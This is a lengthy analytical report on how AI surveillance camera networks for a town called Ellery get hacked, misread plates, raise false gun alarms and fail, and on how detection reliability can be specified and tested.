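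The split arises partly because the operator tried passwords first and used the old flaws only on devices that had resisted, so a camera with both weaknesses counts only under passwords. Most of the cameras were also on ordinary internet connections, so the proportions may be quite different for a police force. The operator did not need a new or clever attack to take over the 14,000 cameras.

Guessing rarely worked on any given device, but the operator did well by trying an enormous number of them. In three attempts on one evening against the same list of about 55,000 addresses, the success rates were 0%, 0.044% and 0.38%. The best attempt opened about 200 devices.

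Eleven cameras shared a password that was not a factory default. Hunt.io suspects that a single installer had used it for many customers. Ellery should therefore ask its contractor who set the passwords on its 200 cameras and where else the contractor has used them.

The 1,923 cameras that intruders entered through old flaws also had a hidden account, which still gives an intruder access after the owner changes the password or, on most firmware, does a factory reset.

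### Whether anyone attacked the AI

Nobody has reported an attack on the camera's recognition model in any of these cases. AI appears mostly as a tool for the intruders, since both the Russian and the reported Israeli operations used software to search more footage than people could watch.

Counts of "AI incidents" can include failures that AI did not cause. The OECD's incident monitor includes the Condor exposure, under the title *Flock Safety AI Cameras Exposed, Leading to Widespread Privacy Breaches* (2025), because the cameras use AI to track people. The harm was real, but it came from an open interface, and the same mistake on a camera without AI would have exposed the same playground.

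The closest case to a confirmed attack on a model is the 2026 theft of the roadside Flock camera, in which the thieves copied its detection models. Nobody has shown that they used the copies to evade other cameras. The wrapped Toyota was a demonstration, not an attempt to hide a crime.

An intruder who has the video or a login rarely needs to fool the detector, which probably explains part of the shortage of recorded evasions. Successful evasions could also go unrecorded, because investigators who later found the footage would probably mistake them for ordinary missed detections.

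When a camera runs AI itself, a break-in can expose the results of its analysis as well as the video. Scientific American notes that some cameras send out numerical descriptions of faces along with the video, so an intruder could identify people even from grainy pictures.

### Closing the common routes

The Dutch services first recommend blocking direct access to cameras from the internet. Owners should turn off the router settings that forward outside traffic to a camera and connect through an encrypted tunnel when they are away. This hides the camera from the scans and stops most password guessing, including the kind used to build the Mirai botnet.

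A firewall doesn't protect a camera that opens a route through the manufacturer's cloud. Ukraine's computer emergency team warned that attackers were using this route to find Dahua cameras behind firewalls, because the cameras' serial numbers follow a predictable pattern (Cybernews, *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting China-made Dahua cameras*). The attackers then guessed passwords or used old flaws. Owners need to turn off the remote service or require a strong login for it.

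Network separation puts the cameras on their own network, with a firewall that permits only the connections they need. In the GeoVision case, this could have kept the intruders away from the organisations' other computers. But separation can make owners careless about security inside the network. Brown told Scientific American that cameras on closed networks often have no passwords, because the designers assume that no attacker will get in. Brown suspects that this applied in Iran. In Ellery, camera 117 needs to reach the vendor's server but not camera 118. If the firewall blocks traffic between cameras, an intruder who gets into one would have to break into the next separately.

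Many old flaws stay useful to attackers for years, but updates close them. The two Dahua flaws in Operation CameraSwarm dated from 2021. According to Cybernews' *Hackers revive old Hikvision camera trick in spy campaign*, somebody tried to exploit a flaw in Hikvision equipment, also from 2021, in Ukraine in September 2026, but GreyNoise, which observed the attempts, could not confirm that any had succeeded. The Dutch services advise buying cameras with several years of security support. For Ellery, that means support lasting at least as long as the contract.

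They recommend unique passwords, a second factor for viewing the stream, and not using the administrator account just to watch video. They also suggest narrowing the view or masking parts of it, which limits what an intruder can learn if the other protections fail. For example, there is no need for a school-gate camera in Ellery to show the bedroom windows across the road.

None of this would have protected a Condor customer, because the vendor had left the interface open and someone had to look from outside to find it. Ellery could search for its own addresses on Shodan and Censys every month, and ask the vendor which of its cameras are used for tests.

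### Break-ins that nobody reports

Spying on a camera network can go unnoticed for longer than a ransomware attack, because spies try to leave the video untouched while ransomware attackers must reveal themselves to get paid. Washington's police had their cameras back within days of a ransomware attack. In Tehran, if the Financial Times is right, intruders watched for years, and the public learned of it only because two people chose to talk.

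Discovering these operations also depends on luck. Hunt.io learned about the 14,530 devices because the operator had left a server open and exposed their own files. A week earlier, Hunt.io had found another Dahua operation, against 58 cameras, through the same kind of mistake. The true number of operations must be larger than the number found. As a hypothetical example, if one operator in twenty is that careless, two discoveries would imply about 40 operations.

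Victims may also choose not to disclose an exposure. When WPTV asked municipalities in its part of Florida whether the Condor exposure had affected them, the Vero Beach police said no and every other municipality declined to answer. Police in Iowa confirmed that it had affected at least one camera in downtown Cedar Rapids, but The Gazette reported that it was unclear how long the fault had lasted.

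Counts of attempted attacks err in the other direction. Cybernews reports that the security company SonicWall recorded 67 million attempted attacks on Hikvision cameras on British networks in 2025. Automated programs produce such numbers by trying the same addresses repeatedly, and the counts don't show how many attempts succeeded.

This record therefore over-represents simple, easily detected methods such as password guessing. A supplier who hid a backdoor, or an insider who sold access to one feed, would leave much less for a scanner or a security company to find. An empty incident log in Ellery would be reassuring only if somebody regularly checked who had logged in to the server, which accounts existed on the cameras, and where the video was going.

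## Failures without an attacker

A camera network can fail without an attack. Mud covers a number plate, a model misreads a digit, a communications room stops working, or one person cancels an alert while another acts on it. These failures are better documented than break-ins because they often end in a wrongful fine, a police stop or a public inquiry. Auditors have traced several from start to finish, and many began outside the recognition model.

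### What reaches the lens

New York City's speed cameras photograph vehicles that exceed the limit by 11 miles an hour or more. A contractor screens the pictures, and a city analyst reviews those that pass. Streetsblog's *Audit* (2024), which covers a review by the city comptroller, reports that the contractor rejected more than 40% of the pictures in 2023. The comptroller put that year's revenue loss from covered or obscured plates at over $100 million. Some drivers cover their plates on purpose and others let them get dirty, and the picture may not show which. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation's Speed Camera* calls the city's supervision of the contractor generally adequate, so careless checking is unlikely to be the main cause of the rejections.

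Darkness also hides things, as it hid people in ordinary clothes from the detector in Huang and colleagues' simulation.

Gun detection sometimes fails because the gun never comes into view of a camera running the software. On 22 January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville walked from a restroom to the cafeteria and fired ten shots in 17 seconds, killing another student. The school was running Omnilert, software that scans video from ordinary security cameras for guns. The company told Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) that the location had cameras, but the student had not shown the gun to any camera running the detector. Omnilert has since advised schools to switch on detection for every eligible camera. That would close some gaps, but an alert at the first shot would have given police only 17 seconds to respond before the shooting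 ended.

### Plates that the software misreads

Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* misinterprets two widely circulated figures about plate readers. It says that 32% of the cars Flock's cameras flagged as stolen in Los Angeles were false positives, and that Flock's cameras in Roseville, California, read plates correctly only 29% of the time.

According to Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time*, the Roseville Police Department counted 1,427 alerts from its cameras for stolen cars or cars linked to felonies in 2023 and 2024. The software had misread the plate in 1,011 of these alerts (71%) and matched it correctly in 416 (29%). These percentages apply only to alerts, so they exclude plates that matched nothing on the hotlist, which are nearly all the plates the cameras read.

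A fairly accurate license plate reader can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose cameras scan a million plates, 100 of which belong to wanted cars, and read 90% of all plates correctly. They find 90 of the wanted cars but misread about 100,000 other plates. If one in 500 of those misreadings matches a hotlist entry, they raise about 200 false alerts, so only 90 of about 290 alerts, or 31%, are correct.

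Roseville's result is therefore compatible with a much better reading rate than 29%, but the police figures don't reveal what it was. Flock's own claim is hard to compare with them. Techdirt quotes the company as saying that its cameras read more than 96% of characters correctly in optimal conditions. If errors were independent, a plate with seven characters would come out entirely right with a probability of

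0.96⁷ ≈ 0.75,

so one plate in four would contain a mistake. Errors tend to cluster in bad pictures, so the true share of spoiled plates would be lower.

Flock blamed Roseville's results partly on old hardware, and on cameras that the city had placed higher and farther from traffic than the company recommends. The city had also asked for views of only the backs of vehicles, to avoid photographing faces. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* responds that Flock installs and maintains its own equipment and could have replaced it. It also reports that the cameras repeatedly misread an 8 as a 9 on one resident's license plate, and the misread number matched a wanted plate every time. Officers learned to ignore the alert. If that car were stolen, the cameras would probably keep misreading its plate, and officers would keep ignoring the alert.

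### Correct readings, wrong records

The Los Angeles figure comes from the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), which covers August and September 2025. For 161 alerts, officers confirmed that the software had read the plate correctly but found that the car was not stolen. Another 337 alerts led them to stolen vehicles. The 32% is 161 divided by the total of 498.

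| | Los Angeles, 32% | Roseville, 29% |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Axon cameras inside patrol cars | Fixed Flock cameras |
| What the figure compares | 161 cars found not to be stolen, out of 498 with a recorded result | 416 correct matches, out of 1,427 alerts |
| Plate readings | Correct in all 161 cases | Wrong in 1,011 cases |
| Likely source of the error | Outdated hotlist entries | The reading of the plate |

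The 32% is a rough figure. Axon's software lets an officer record only one outcome, and if the officer chooses none, it records "no action taken". That category holds 4,575 alerts, some of which may also have involved cars that were not stolen. The inspector general's categories overlap, and they add up to more than the 5,911 different plates in the data. According to the review, the records are neither complete nor accurate.

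404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* says that police pulled over 161 people, but the inspector general counted 161 alerts and did not establish that each one ended in a stop. In response to the review, the police said that these alerts usually happened because another force or the car's owner was slow to clear a recovered vehicle from the list. Entries in California's state database stay there until the force that made them removes them, whereas plates that Los Angeles officers add by hand to their own list expire after three days. The department later let its Flock contract lapse, although the 161 alerts came from Axon's cameras.

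An outdated entry matters because the alert doesn't include the reason the plate is on the list. Officers often respond with a high-risk stop, in which they call for backup and air support and order the driver out.

An incomplete hotlist entry can do the same damage. In 2026, police in Minnesota stopped the journalist Joel Feder, who was reviewing a car that a Californian force had apparently listed as stolen. Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026) quotes Flock's explanation that the entry was 34 DTM, while the plate on Feder's car was 34 10 DTM, with the 10 in small characters that the software did not read. Flock says the software would have raised the alert even if it had read them, because it accepts partial matches at the request of police, who sometimes have only part of a plate. Flock also says it trains officers to compare the whole plate with the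 entry.

Server settings caused a larger error in New York, where Hayden AI supplies bus-mounted cameras that photograph vehicles blocking bus lanes. OPB's *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (2025) reports that the company's "programming error" produced about 800 wrongful tickets. The system also issued about 3,000 tickets during a 60-day period when drivers should have received only warnings. The transit authority uses that period to find and fix faults before anybody has to pay, so the second error removed a safeguard against errors like the first.

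The city says that a person reviews every violation from its automated cameras. Jalopnik's *New York City's $83 Million AI Bus Cameras* reports that there are more than 40,000 a day, and that the city would not say how many reviewers it has or how they missed these errors. At 30 seconds each, 40,000 reviews would take about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. Closer review might not have caught the 3,000, since a car in a bus lane looks the same on the last day of a warning period as on the day after. The city cancelled the tickets and refunded the drivers who had paid.

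### Three stations, one communications room

In April 2022, surveillance cameras at the 25th Street, 36th Street and 45th Street subway stations in Brooklyn failed before the subway shooting. They were ordinary cameras, but any detection software that relied on their feeds would also have stopped working.

Two official accounts of the outage give different start dates. In a letter dated 2 May 2022, which Good Morning America quotes, the transit authority's head wrote that technicians had replaced a fan unit on the morning of 8 April, but that diagnostics still showed a problem. According to the letter, the cameras failed on 11 April while technicians were installing new communication hardware. He attributed the outage to a "failure of hardware and software" in the communications room that served the stations. The authority's inspector general interviewed 40 people and concluded that the feeds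 had already failed on 8 April, according to Newsday.

The outage was about three days longer in the second account, which came from the inspector general. That account is probably more accurate, because the inspector general had more time and less reason to understate the outage. In both accounts, technicians were still working in the room when the gunman attacked on 12 April. By the inspector general's dating, the cameras had then been off for four days.

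The cause of the original fault is unknown, but the causes of the delay are known. 8 April was a Friday, and Gothamist reports that the team responsible for the equipment did not hear about the outage until Monday. It also reports that the backup the authority said it had built in did not prevent the outage. Fox News quotes the inspector general's finding of "shortfalls in staffing, maintenance, and internal controls". The fault was in equipment that the cameras shared, whereas a fault in one camera's memory, such as an accidental bit error, would have removed only one view.

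### Two false alarms, from picture to police

At 7:04 p.m. on 20 October 2025, Omnilert sent an alert about a student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) reports that two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police had reviewed the picture and cancelled the alert by 7:06, but that the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer at 7:17. That officer called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

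The human check had worked, but the principal acted before noticing the cancellation. Fifteen people received the alert, most of them only for information. According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed the link and zoomed in on the student's hand. The cancellation came in a separate text, which is easy to overlook while enlarging a picture on a phone. The principal tried to contact the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds.

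Four students are now suing the school system, the police and Omnilert. According to their complaint, as summarised in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers, several with guns drawn, made the boys kneel, handcuffed and searched them, and found a bag of crisps.

The company blamed the model's mistake on the lighting on the bag and other image problems, while the inspector general found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand. Both could be true, but neither account includes a test, such as running the detector on the same picture without the bag. The inspector general also found no bias in the software, reasoning that it considers objects and not a person's race. This argument is weak, because a detector that never receives race as an input can still make more errors for some groups,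 as the face-matching system did for Black women. Comparing the detector's error rates across groups would settle whether it is biased.

Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, adds that Omnilert's staff normally review alerts before passing them to a school. If they did so here, they accepted a picture that the next reviewers rejected within two minutes.

Seven weeks later, a human check failed in a different way. On 9 December 2025, ZeroEyes' software flagged a figure in camouflage at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, holding an object like a shouldered rifle. The company's analysts are supposed to confirm each detection before they notify anyone, but Jacobs concludes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that this step apparently failed. The school locked down and police rushed there. According to Zalaznick, in *A school locked down after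 AI flagged a gun*, dispatchers looked at the picture again only after an officer had searched classrooms and found nobody, and they then suggested that the rifle might be a band instrument.

The model had mistaken a clarinet for a gun. The student told the officer that the camouflage was a costume for the school's Christmas dress-up day, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025) quotes the police report's description of the pose, which explains why a person might agree with the software. The reviewers saw the same misleading picture as the model, and only after the model had flagged a gun. The dispatchers had no better picture, but by then an officer in the building had found nothing wrong.

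### One real gun in 6,000 alerts

Suppose that a transport operator runs gun detection on 500 cameras, and each camera raises one false alarm a month. That makes

500 × 12 = 6,000

false alarms a year, or about 16 a day. If one person really draws a gun in front of a camera that year, and the software detects it, about one alert in 6,000 is true.

One false alarm per camera per month is already a demanding standard, because a camera that analyses five frames a second processes about 13 million frames in that time. For half of the alerts to be true, the whole 500-camera network could raise only one false alarm a year, or one per camera every 500 years.

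Human review helps a great deal, but most of the alerts that reach the police can still be false. If reviewers dismissed 99% of false alarms and passed on 95% of real guns, they would still send the police 60 false alarms a year and an average of 0.95 real ones, so about one alert in 64 would be true. A second reviewer would probably dismiss less than 99% of the remaining false alarms, because a picture that fools one person may well fool another. Reviewers also learn from experience that the next picture is almost certainly harmless, which makes them more likely to dismiss a real gun.

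Baltimore County's system produced thousands of alerts from 2023 onwards, and fewer than 1% needed a police response. In KTNV's *Las Vegas private school adds AI gun detection technology to campus security*, a ZeroEyes executive said the company had sent clients about 4,000 alerts in 2026, of which just over 160, or 4%, led police to apprehend somebody. The company's analysts had already approved those alerts. The other 96% were not all mistakes, since an alert may concern a legally carried gun or somebody who left before police arrived. The company has not published how many were mistakes.

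### Checking, monitoring and falling back

Roseville's police check alerts thoroughly. A dispatcher compares the picture with the hotlist entry and asks the force that made the entry whether it still wants the car. An officer then has to find the car, read its plate directly and confirm the number with the dispatcher. The police say that none of the 1,011 misreads led to a stop. Calling the other force would also have caught many of Los Angeles's outdated entries. The call is practical because Roseville received only about two such alerts a day, and because police can usually wait a few minutes before stopping a stolen car. In Los Angeles, officers need only attempt to verify an alert before a stop. Weak checks matter because the cameras make so many errors. Flock claims that its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates, and the Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing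 cities over plate readers, calculates that this implies well over a billion wrong readings a month. Most of those would match nothing on a hotlist, but officers have to catch the ones that do.

A gun alert allows much less time. Baltimore County could have sent the alert only to its reviewers and told the principal once they had decided, which would have delayed the principal's notice by about two minutes. The inspector general recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts and moving staff from text messages to the company's app, so that everyone sees alerts in the same form. Ellery could also have a cancellation replace the original picture on every phone that received it.

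Health monitoring would have shortened the Brooklyn outage. If each camera sends a short signal every minute, a server can raise an alert almost at once when the signal stops, though somebody still has to be on duty on a Friday night to respond. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also recommends recording how many detections each device makes and how confident they are. If camera 117 normally records 5,000 passers-by a day and suddenly records 2,000, either the road is closed or something is wrong with the picture. These records show only changes, so they would miss a camera that has misread plates since a contractor first mounted it too high.

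Monitoring also produces alerts. The Centre advises owners to reserve immediate warnings for serious events, such as a failed integrity check, and to review smaller anomalies later, so that staff keep paying attention.

When something fails, the system should lose as little as possible. A camera can store its readings when the mobile link drops, send plain video when the model fails, and process fewer frames when its battery runs low. Each of these fallbacks may mislead people who don't know about it. A stored alert that arrives 40 minutes late could send a patrol after a car that has long gone, so operators need to see when the camera made the reading.

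### Why misses rarely appear in the record

Misses are harder to discover than false alarms. A false alarm leaves a log entry and often a person with a complaint. New York's mistaken bus-camera tickets, for example, went to thousands of drivers, any of whom could object. A miss leaves no record at the time, and people discover it only if the crime comes to light in some other way and somebody then checks the cameras. The miss at Antioch High School came to light because the student fired the gun. If the same cameras missed a gun that a student carried in and took home again, no record would show it.

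Plate readers similarly raise no alert for a stolen car carrying a stolen plate until the plate's owner notices it is missing. Los Angeles officers recovered 24 stolen plates from vehicles that nobody had reported stolen, and the inspector general notes that thieves fit such plates to stolen cars to avoid detection. The readers could find those 24 only because the plates were on a hotlist.

Most detectors have no independent trigger to record the events they miss, so their misses can be counted only in a test where the testers know in advance what the cameras should find. New York's speed cameras are a partial exception because the speed measurement triggers the picture whether or not the plate is legible, so the city knows how many pictures it had to reject.

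## How detection reliability is tested

Testers who stage events to count misses also need a written requirement to compare the count with. "95% accurate" is not a usable requirement because it doesn't specify the event, the light, the distance or the number of false alarms the city will accept. For this reason, Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives both the share of listed people the face-matching software finds and the share of other people it wrongly flags.

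### A complete requirement for Ellery

Suppose Ellery wants its 20 school-gate cameras to report anyone who enters the grounds at night. A requirement the city could enforce might read as follows.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Event | Between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., a person walks, runs, climbs or crawls through a school gateway into a marked zone |
| Conditions | All seasons; dry weather, rain, or fog with at least 50 metres' visibility; street lamps on; people 3 to 25 metres from the camera, alone or in groups |
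| Misses | At most 10% overall, and at most 20% in any one condition or for any one group of people |
| False alarms | At most 0.1 per camera per day |
| Response time | Alert on an operator's screen within ten seconds; a later alert counts as a miss |
| Working time | Each camera works for 99% of the night hours each month, and no more than two are down at once |
| Validity | The figures apply to one camera model, firmware version, recognition model, threshold and mounting height |

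At the false-alarm limit, the 20 cameras produce two false alarms a night, which two operators can easily check. A camera that works 99% of the time and detects 90% of people while working will catch about 89% of them. Simultaneous outages are limited because a two-hour server failure would leave every school unmonitored, even though each camera would stay within its 2.4-hour monthly outage allowance.

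Setting separate error limits for each condition and group prevents a system from passing on a good average when it performs badly in one of them. The news site DIGIT reports that when the National Physical Laboratory tested the software that searches Britain's Police National Database, the false-positive rate in some circumstances was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people.

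### Recorded footage

Tests on recorded footage are the cheapest to repeat, and they present every product with the same events. The UK government built a library of such footage called i-LIDS. Its user guide, the Home Office's *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems* (2011), defines each event precisely. For example, an illegally parked car has to stop in a marked zone and stay still for more than sixty seconds. In another scenario, actors approach a security fence by walking, crawling, rolling or carrying a ladder. For that scenario, the guide lists rabbits, bats, insects on the lens and flickering lights as likely causes of false alarms.

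Each main scenario has three sets of about 24 hours. Manufacturers could obtain two of them, for developing and checking their software, and the Home Office kept the third for its own test so that nobody could tune a product to it. A system had ten seconds to report an event, and any later alarm counted as false. The score combined recall r, the share of real events detected, with precision p, the share of alarms that were real:

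F1 = (1 + α) r p / (r + α p).

The weight α depends on the use. For live alerts at a fence it was 0.65, which favours detectors with few false alarms. For software that only triggers a recording for later review it was 75, so the score depends almost entirely on recall. A detector with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.5 would score 0.61 for live alerts and 0.89 for recording. A detector with a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 0.9 would score 0.68 and 0.50.

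Precision measured on staged footage doesn't apply to the street, because actors make events more common in the footage than they are in real use. Where real events are as rare as in the case of one gun in 6,000 alerts, even a detector with high precision on the footage will raise mostly false alarms. Ellery's requirement therefore limits false alarms per camera per day, a rate that doesn't depend on how rare the event is.

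The Home Office also kept the pass marks secret, so a buyer could learn that a product had passed but not how much it missed. The government stopped distributing the footage in November 2014, according to its *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems* page, and BRE, a British testing company, continued to offer commercial evaluations.

### The international standard

SecurityWorldMarket's *Euralarm members help define video analytics standards* (2017) reported that no standard covered video analytics and that buyers had no way to compare products. A draft existed by then, but it took almost nine more years to finish. It became Part 6 of IEC 62676, the international series on video surveillance, and covers the testing and grading of software that analyses video in real time. The catalogue entry for IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026) lists it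 as a first edition, published on 18 February 2026.

The Slovenian edition of *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (SIST, 2026) sets out criteria for ten tasks: detecting moving objects, unattended objects, removed objects, line crossing, intrusion, wrong-way movement and loitering; counting; measuring crowd density; and classifying objects. Its degrees of difficulty cover night, poor light, camera shake and obscured views, and a spreadsheet formula turns the results into a grade. Several annexes reuse i-LIDS scenarios. European countries have until 30 April 2027 to adopt the standard.

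The standard's ten tasks do not include face matching, plate reading or gun detection, so a good grade for intrusion detection is not evidence that a system can detect guns. Systems that run on the camera itself may accept input only through the lens, so the standard describes pointing the camera at a monitor that plays the test footage. This tests the whole camera, but a monitor can't reproduce the real brightness of headlights or low sun.

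### Faces in photographs, on video and in the street

Face matching has the most extensive test record, and its results show how much scores depend on the realism of the test. NIST tests search algorithms on still photographs. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) reports that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose sharply in the ranking in September. Policing Insight describes a leaderboard, apparently NIST's, on which the top 16 algorithms each missed under 1% of faces with false positives held at 0.3%.

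The National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight's software on 2022 video of volunteers walking in London and Cardiff, which it had also used to test a rival product from NEC. The conditions were fairly easy for the software. All five days were bright and sunny, and the volunteers were told not to look down at their phones while approaching the camera. Their watchlist photographs were taken that same day, whereas a real watchlist may hold a custody picture that is years old.

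Researchers from the University of Cambridge tested the software in the street. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that 188 actors walked past police vans in Chelmsford with the vans' cameras operating. At threshold 55, the software found 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. In the laboratory, it found 89% at the same threshold. Even if each actor counts only once, chance explains about seven of the 38 percentage points between the two results. The rest must come from differences in cameras, light, photographs, walkers or software version, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

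The Cambridge study also found that the software recognised Black participants significantly more often than others. The laboratory found that Black men were recognised most often, but the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. False matches were rare in both tests. In the Cambridge trial, four of the six people wrongly matched were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. If false matches were random across participants, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time.

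Live operation is the most realistic test, but it can measure only false matches, not missed ones. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that London's rail police spent £320,000 to scan more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. The lack of arrests could mean that no wanted people walked by or that the software missed them. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* gives the company's figures for Essex since April.

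| Test | Sample | Listed people found | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored video, London and Cardiff | 401 people, about 4,000 walks | 89% | 7, against 180,000 photographs |
| Actors in Chelmsford | 188 actors | 50.7% | 6 people |
| Live, London stations | Over 500,000 faces | Unknown | 1 |
| Live, Essex since April 2026 | 353,000 faces | Unknown | None |

Based on the laboratory's results, a watchlist of 1,800 should produce one false match per 57,000 faces, or about six among Essex's 353,000, but Essex had none. Its watchlists may have been shorter, or the software may have improved. The groups with the most false matches also probably made up a larger share of the laboratory's volunteers than of an Essex crowd.

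Gun detection also needs staged trials, because real guns rarely appear on camera. Britain's National Protective Security Authority has a test method for walk-through weapon screening. Xtract One, which sells a screening gateway, notes that the method has no pass mark and that the authority does not endorse products. A city buying gun-detecting cameras could run its own trial with replica guns in a closed school, after warning the police.

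### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a detector misses a fraction p of events, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the largest p that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Thirty trials without a miss support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 10%. A claim of below 1% needs 300 such trials, and one of below 0.1% needs about 3,000. If testers see one miss, the 0.1% claim needs about 4,700 trials.

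The rule also applies to false alarms. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition* describes a British trial of face matching for immigration enforcement, with about 7,500 faces, no false alerts and a target rate of 0.1%. Three divided by 7,500 is 0.04%, so the trial was large enough to support its target, at least for the watchlist and conditions it used. For a rate over time, n is the number of camera-days. A vendor that promises one false alarm per camera per month needs about 90 camera-days without a false alarm to support that claim, so a 24-hour video set is far too short.

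Independence is the condition that real tests most often fail to meet. This rule gives a limit of about one in 1,300 on the false-match rate in the National Physical Laboratory's test at threshold 63, but it treats all 4,000 walks as independent. Each volunteer walked about ten times, and the seven false matches at threshold 55 came from only three people. Someone who resembles a face on the watchlist will resemble it on every walk. If a person's ten walks always gave the same result, the effective sample would be 401, and the limit would be about one in 130. The right limit lies between these two figures.

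Ellery's limit of 10% is easier to check. If volunteers make 300 night-time entries and the cameras miss no more than 20, the city can be at least 95% confident that the true miss rate is under 10%. To pass reliably, the vendor needs a true miss rate well below 10%. A camera with a rate of 7% would fail this test about half the time, and one with a rate of 5% would pass about 93% of the time.

Checking each condition separately is harder. If the 300 entries cover ten conditions with 30 entries each, a third miss in any condition puts the 20% limit in doubt. A camera that misses 5% of people in every condition would still have three or more misses in at least one of the ten about seven times in eight. A poor result in one condition should therefore lead to more trials there before anyone rejects the camera.

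### Why scores fall after installation

For i-LIDS, the Home Office asked manufacturers to optimise one channel for each camera view in the footage, so the scores came from software tuned to a few known views. Ellery has 200 views, and nobody will tune the software as carefully for each one. Manufacturers also received feedback on their systems' weaknesses, so by entering repeatedly they could gradually fit a product to the private footage without seeing it.

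Seasons affect detection in ways that a short trial can't cover. All of the laboratory's face video comes from July and August, so it contains no winter coats, scarves or umbrellas, and no low sun behind the walkers. Even within those two months, the day and place of recording affected the detection rate slightly more than the walkers' ethnicity and gender did.

Compression can do similar damage. The i-LIDS files store every frame separately, whereas a camera on a mobile connection typically saves data by transmitting only the changes between frames and discarding fine detail. This does the most damage at night, when noise makes every frame different from the last. An on-board detector that processes the picture before compression avoids the problem, but a server that analyses the transmitted video does not. Tests of cloud-based recognition should therefore specify the bit rate.

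A firmware update can lower detection scores even when the recognition model stays the same, because the model learned from images made by an earlier version of the image processor. For example, a new setting that makes night video look cleaner to an operator may blur the outline of a distant person.

### Retesting after an update

A test result applies only to the product version tested. For example, the catalogue of security equipment kept by the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) lists version 5.0 of a fence-monitoring system from Digital Barriers. Test results for that version would not be evidence for version 5.1.

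Essex shows how easily test results can stop applying to the system in use. The campaign group Big Brother Watch noted that the force had planned to set its threshold "at 0.6 or above", a figure from the laboratory's test of NEC's software, while Essex uses Corsight's. The two products' scores aren't on a common scale, so the figure didn't apply to Corsight's software. After the Cambridge results, the supplier changed its software to reduce the differences between groups. Essex Police resumed deployments after considering both studies, its own records and advice from the police's chief scientific adviser, but its account doesn't mention a trial of the changed software. If the force has installed that version, the 50.7% and 89% figures don't measure its performance.

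A full staged trial after every monthly update would cost too much. A cheaper first step is to compare the old and new models on the same stored footage, which can also expose a tampered model. Suppose that, of 1,000 known events, the old model missed 80 and the new one misses 70. The new model may have found 70 people that the old one missed and lost 60 that the old one found. The difference of ten between those two counts is well within chance, so it is weak evidence of an improvement. The 60 new misses matter more than the lower total. If most of them are people carrying umbrellas, the update would give all 200 cameras the same weakness on the same night.

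Stored footage can't test a firmware update that changes the picture, because the old firmware has already processed the recording. To test such an update, the city would have to film a monitor with an updated camera or repeat some of the staged entries. A sensible rule would be to repeat 30 entries in the hardest condition after any firmware change, and the full 300 after a new model, a new camera type or a changed mounting height. A changed threshold needs only a recount, provided the testers kept the score for every event and every false alarm below the old threshold.

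### Average conditions and a chosen worst case

Testing under ordinary conditions gives an average miss rate, with each condition weighted by how often it occurs. An attacker, such as a driver who knows a weakness that all the cameras share, can deliberately create the condition with the highest miss rate.

The 3/n rule does not bound the miss rate for people who try to evade detection. Suppose that the cameras always miss a person who crawls under a dark blanket, and that one entrant in 1,000 does this by chance. The chance that 300 random entries include no such person is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%, so the test would probably not reveal the problem. Three thousand clean trials would suggest that such entrants are rarer than one in 1,000, but a method that few people use by chance may still be easy to use on purpose. Printed patterns made to defeat detectors don't occur in ordinary traffic,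 so a random sample would not contain one.

Ordinary tests are still useful for judging security against attackers, because the worst case can't be better than the average. If cameras miss 30% of ordinary people at night, a burglar who makes no special effort has roughly a 30% chance of being missed. A bad result is therefore enough to reject a system on security grounds, but a good result isn't enough to accept it. Most burglars don't study detectors. They wear dark clothes and hoods, which a trial can include in realistic proportions. Results broken down by condition show defenders where to look for weaknesses first. They would show attackers the same thing, which is a reason to publish overall rates and give the detailed table only to the people who need it.

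The i-LIDS fence footage partly represents a worst case, because its actors crawl, roll and creep as an intruder might. But every manufacturer can read the guide that lists these methods, and an intruder could try one that isn't listed.

Dela Cruz and colleagues argue that tests of deliberate evasion should judge attacks over whole tracks, vary the camera, distance and sensor type, and use disguises that someone could plausibly wear. Such tests still cover only the attacks their designers thought of.

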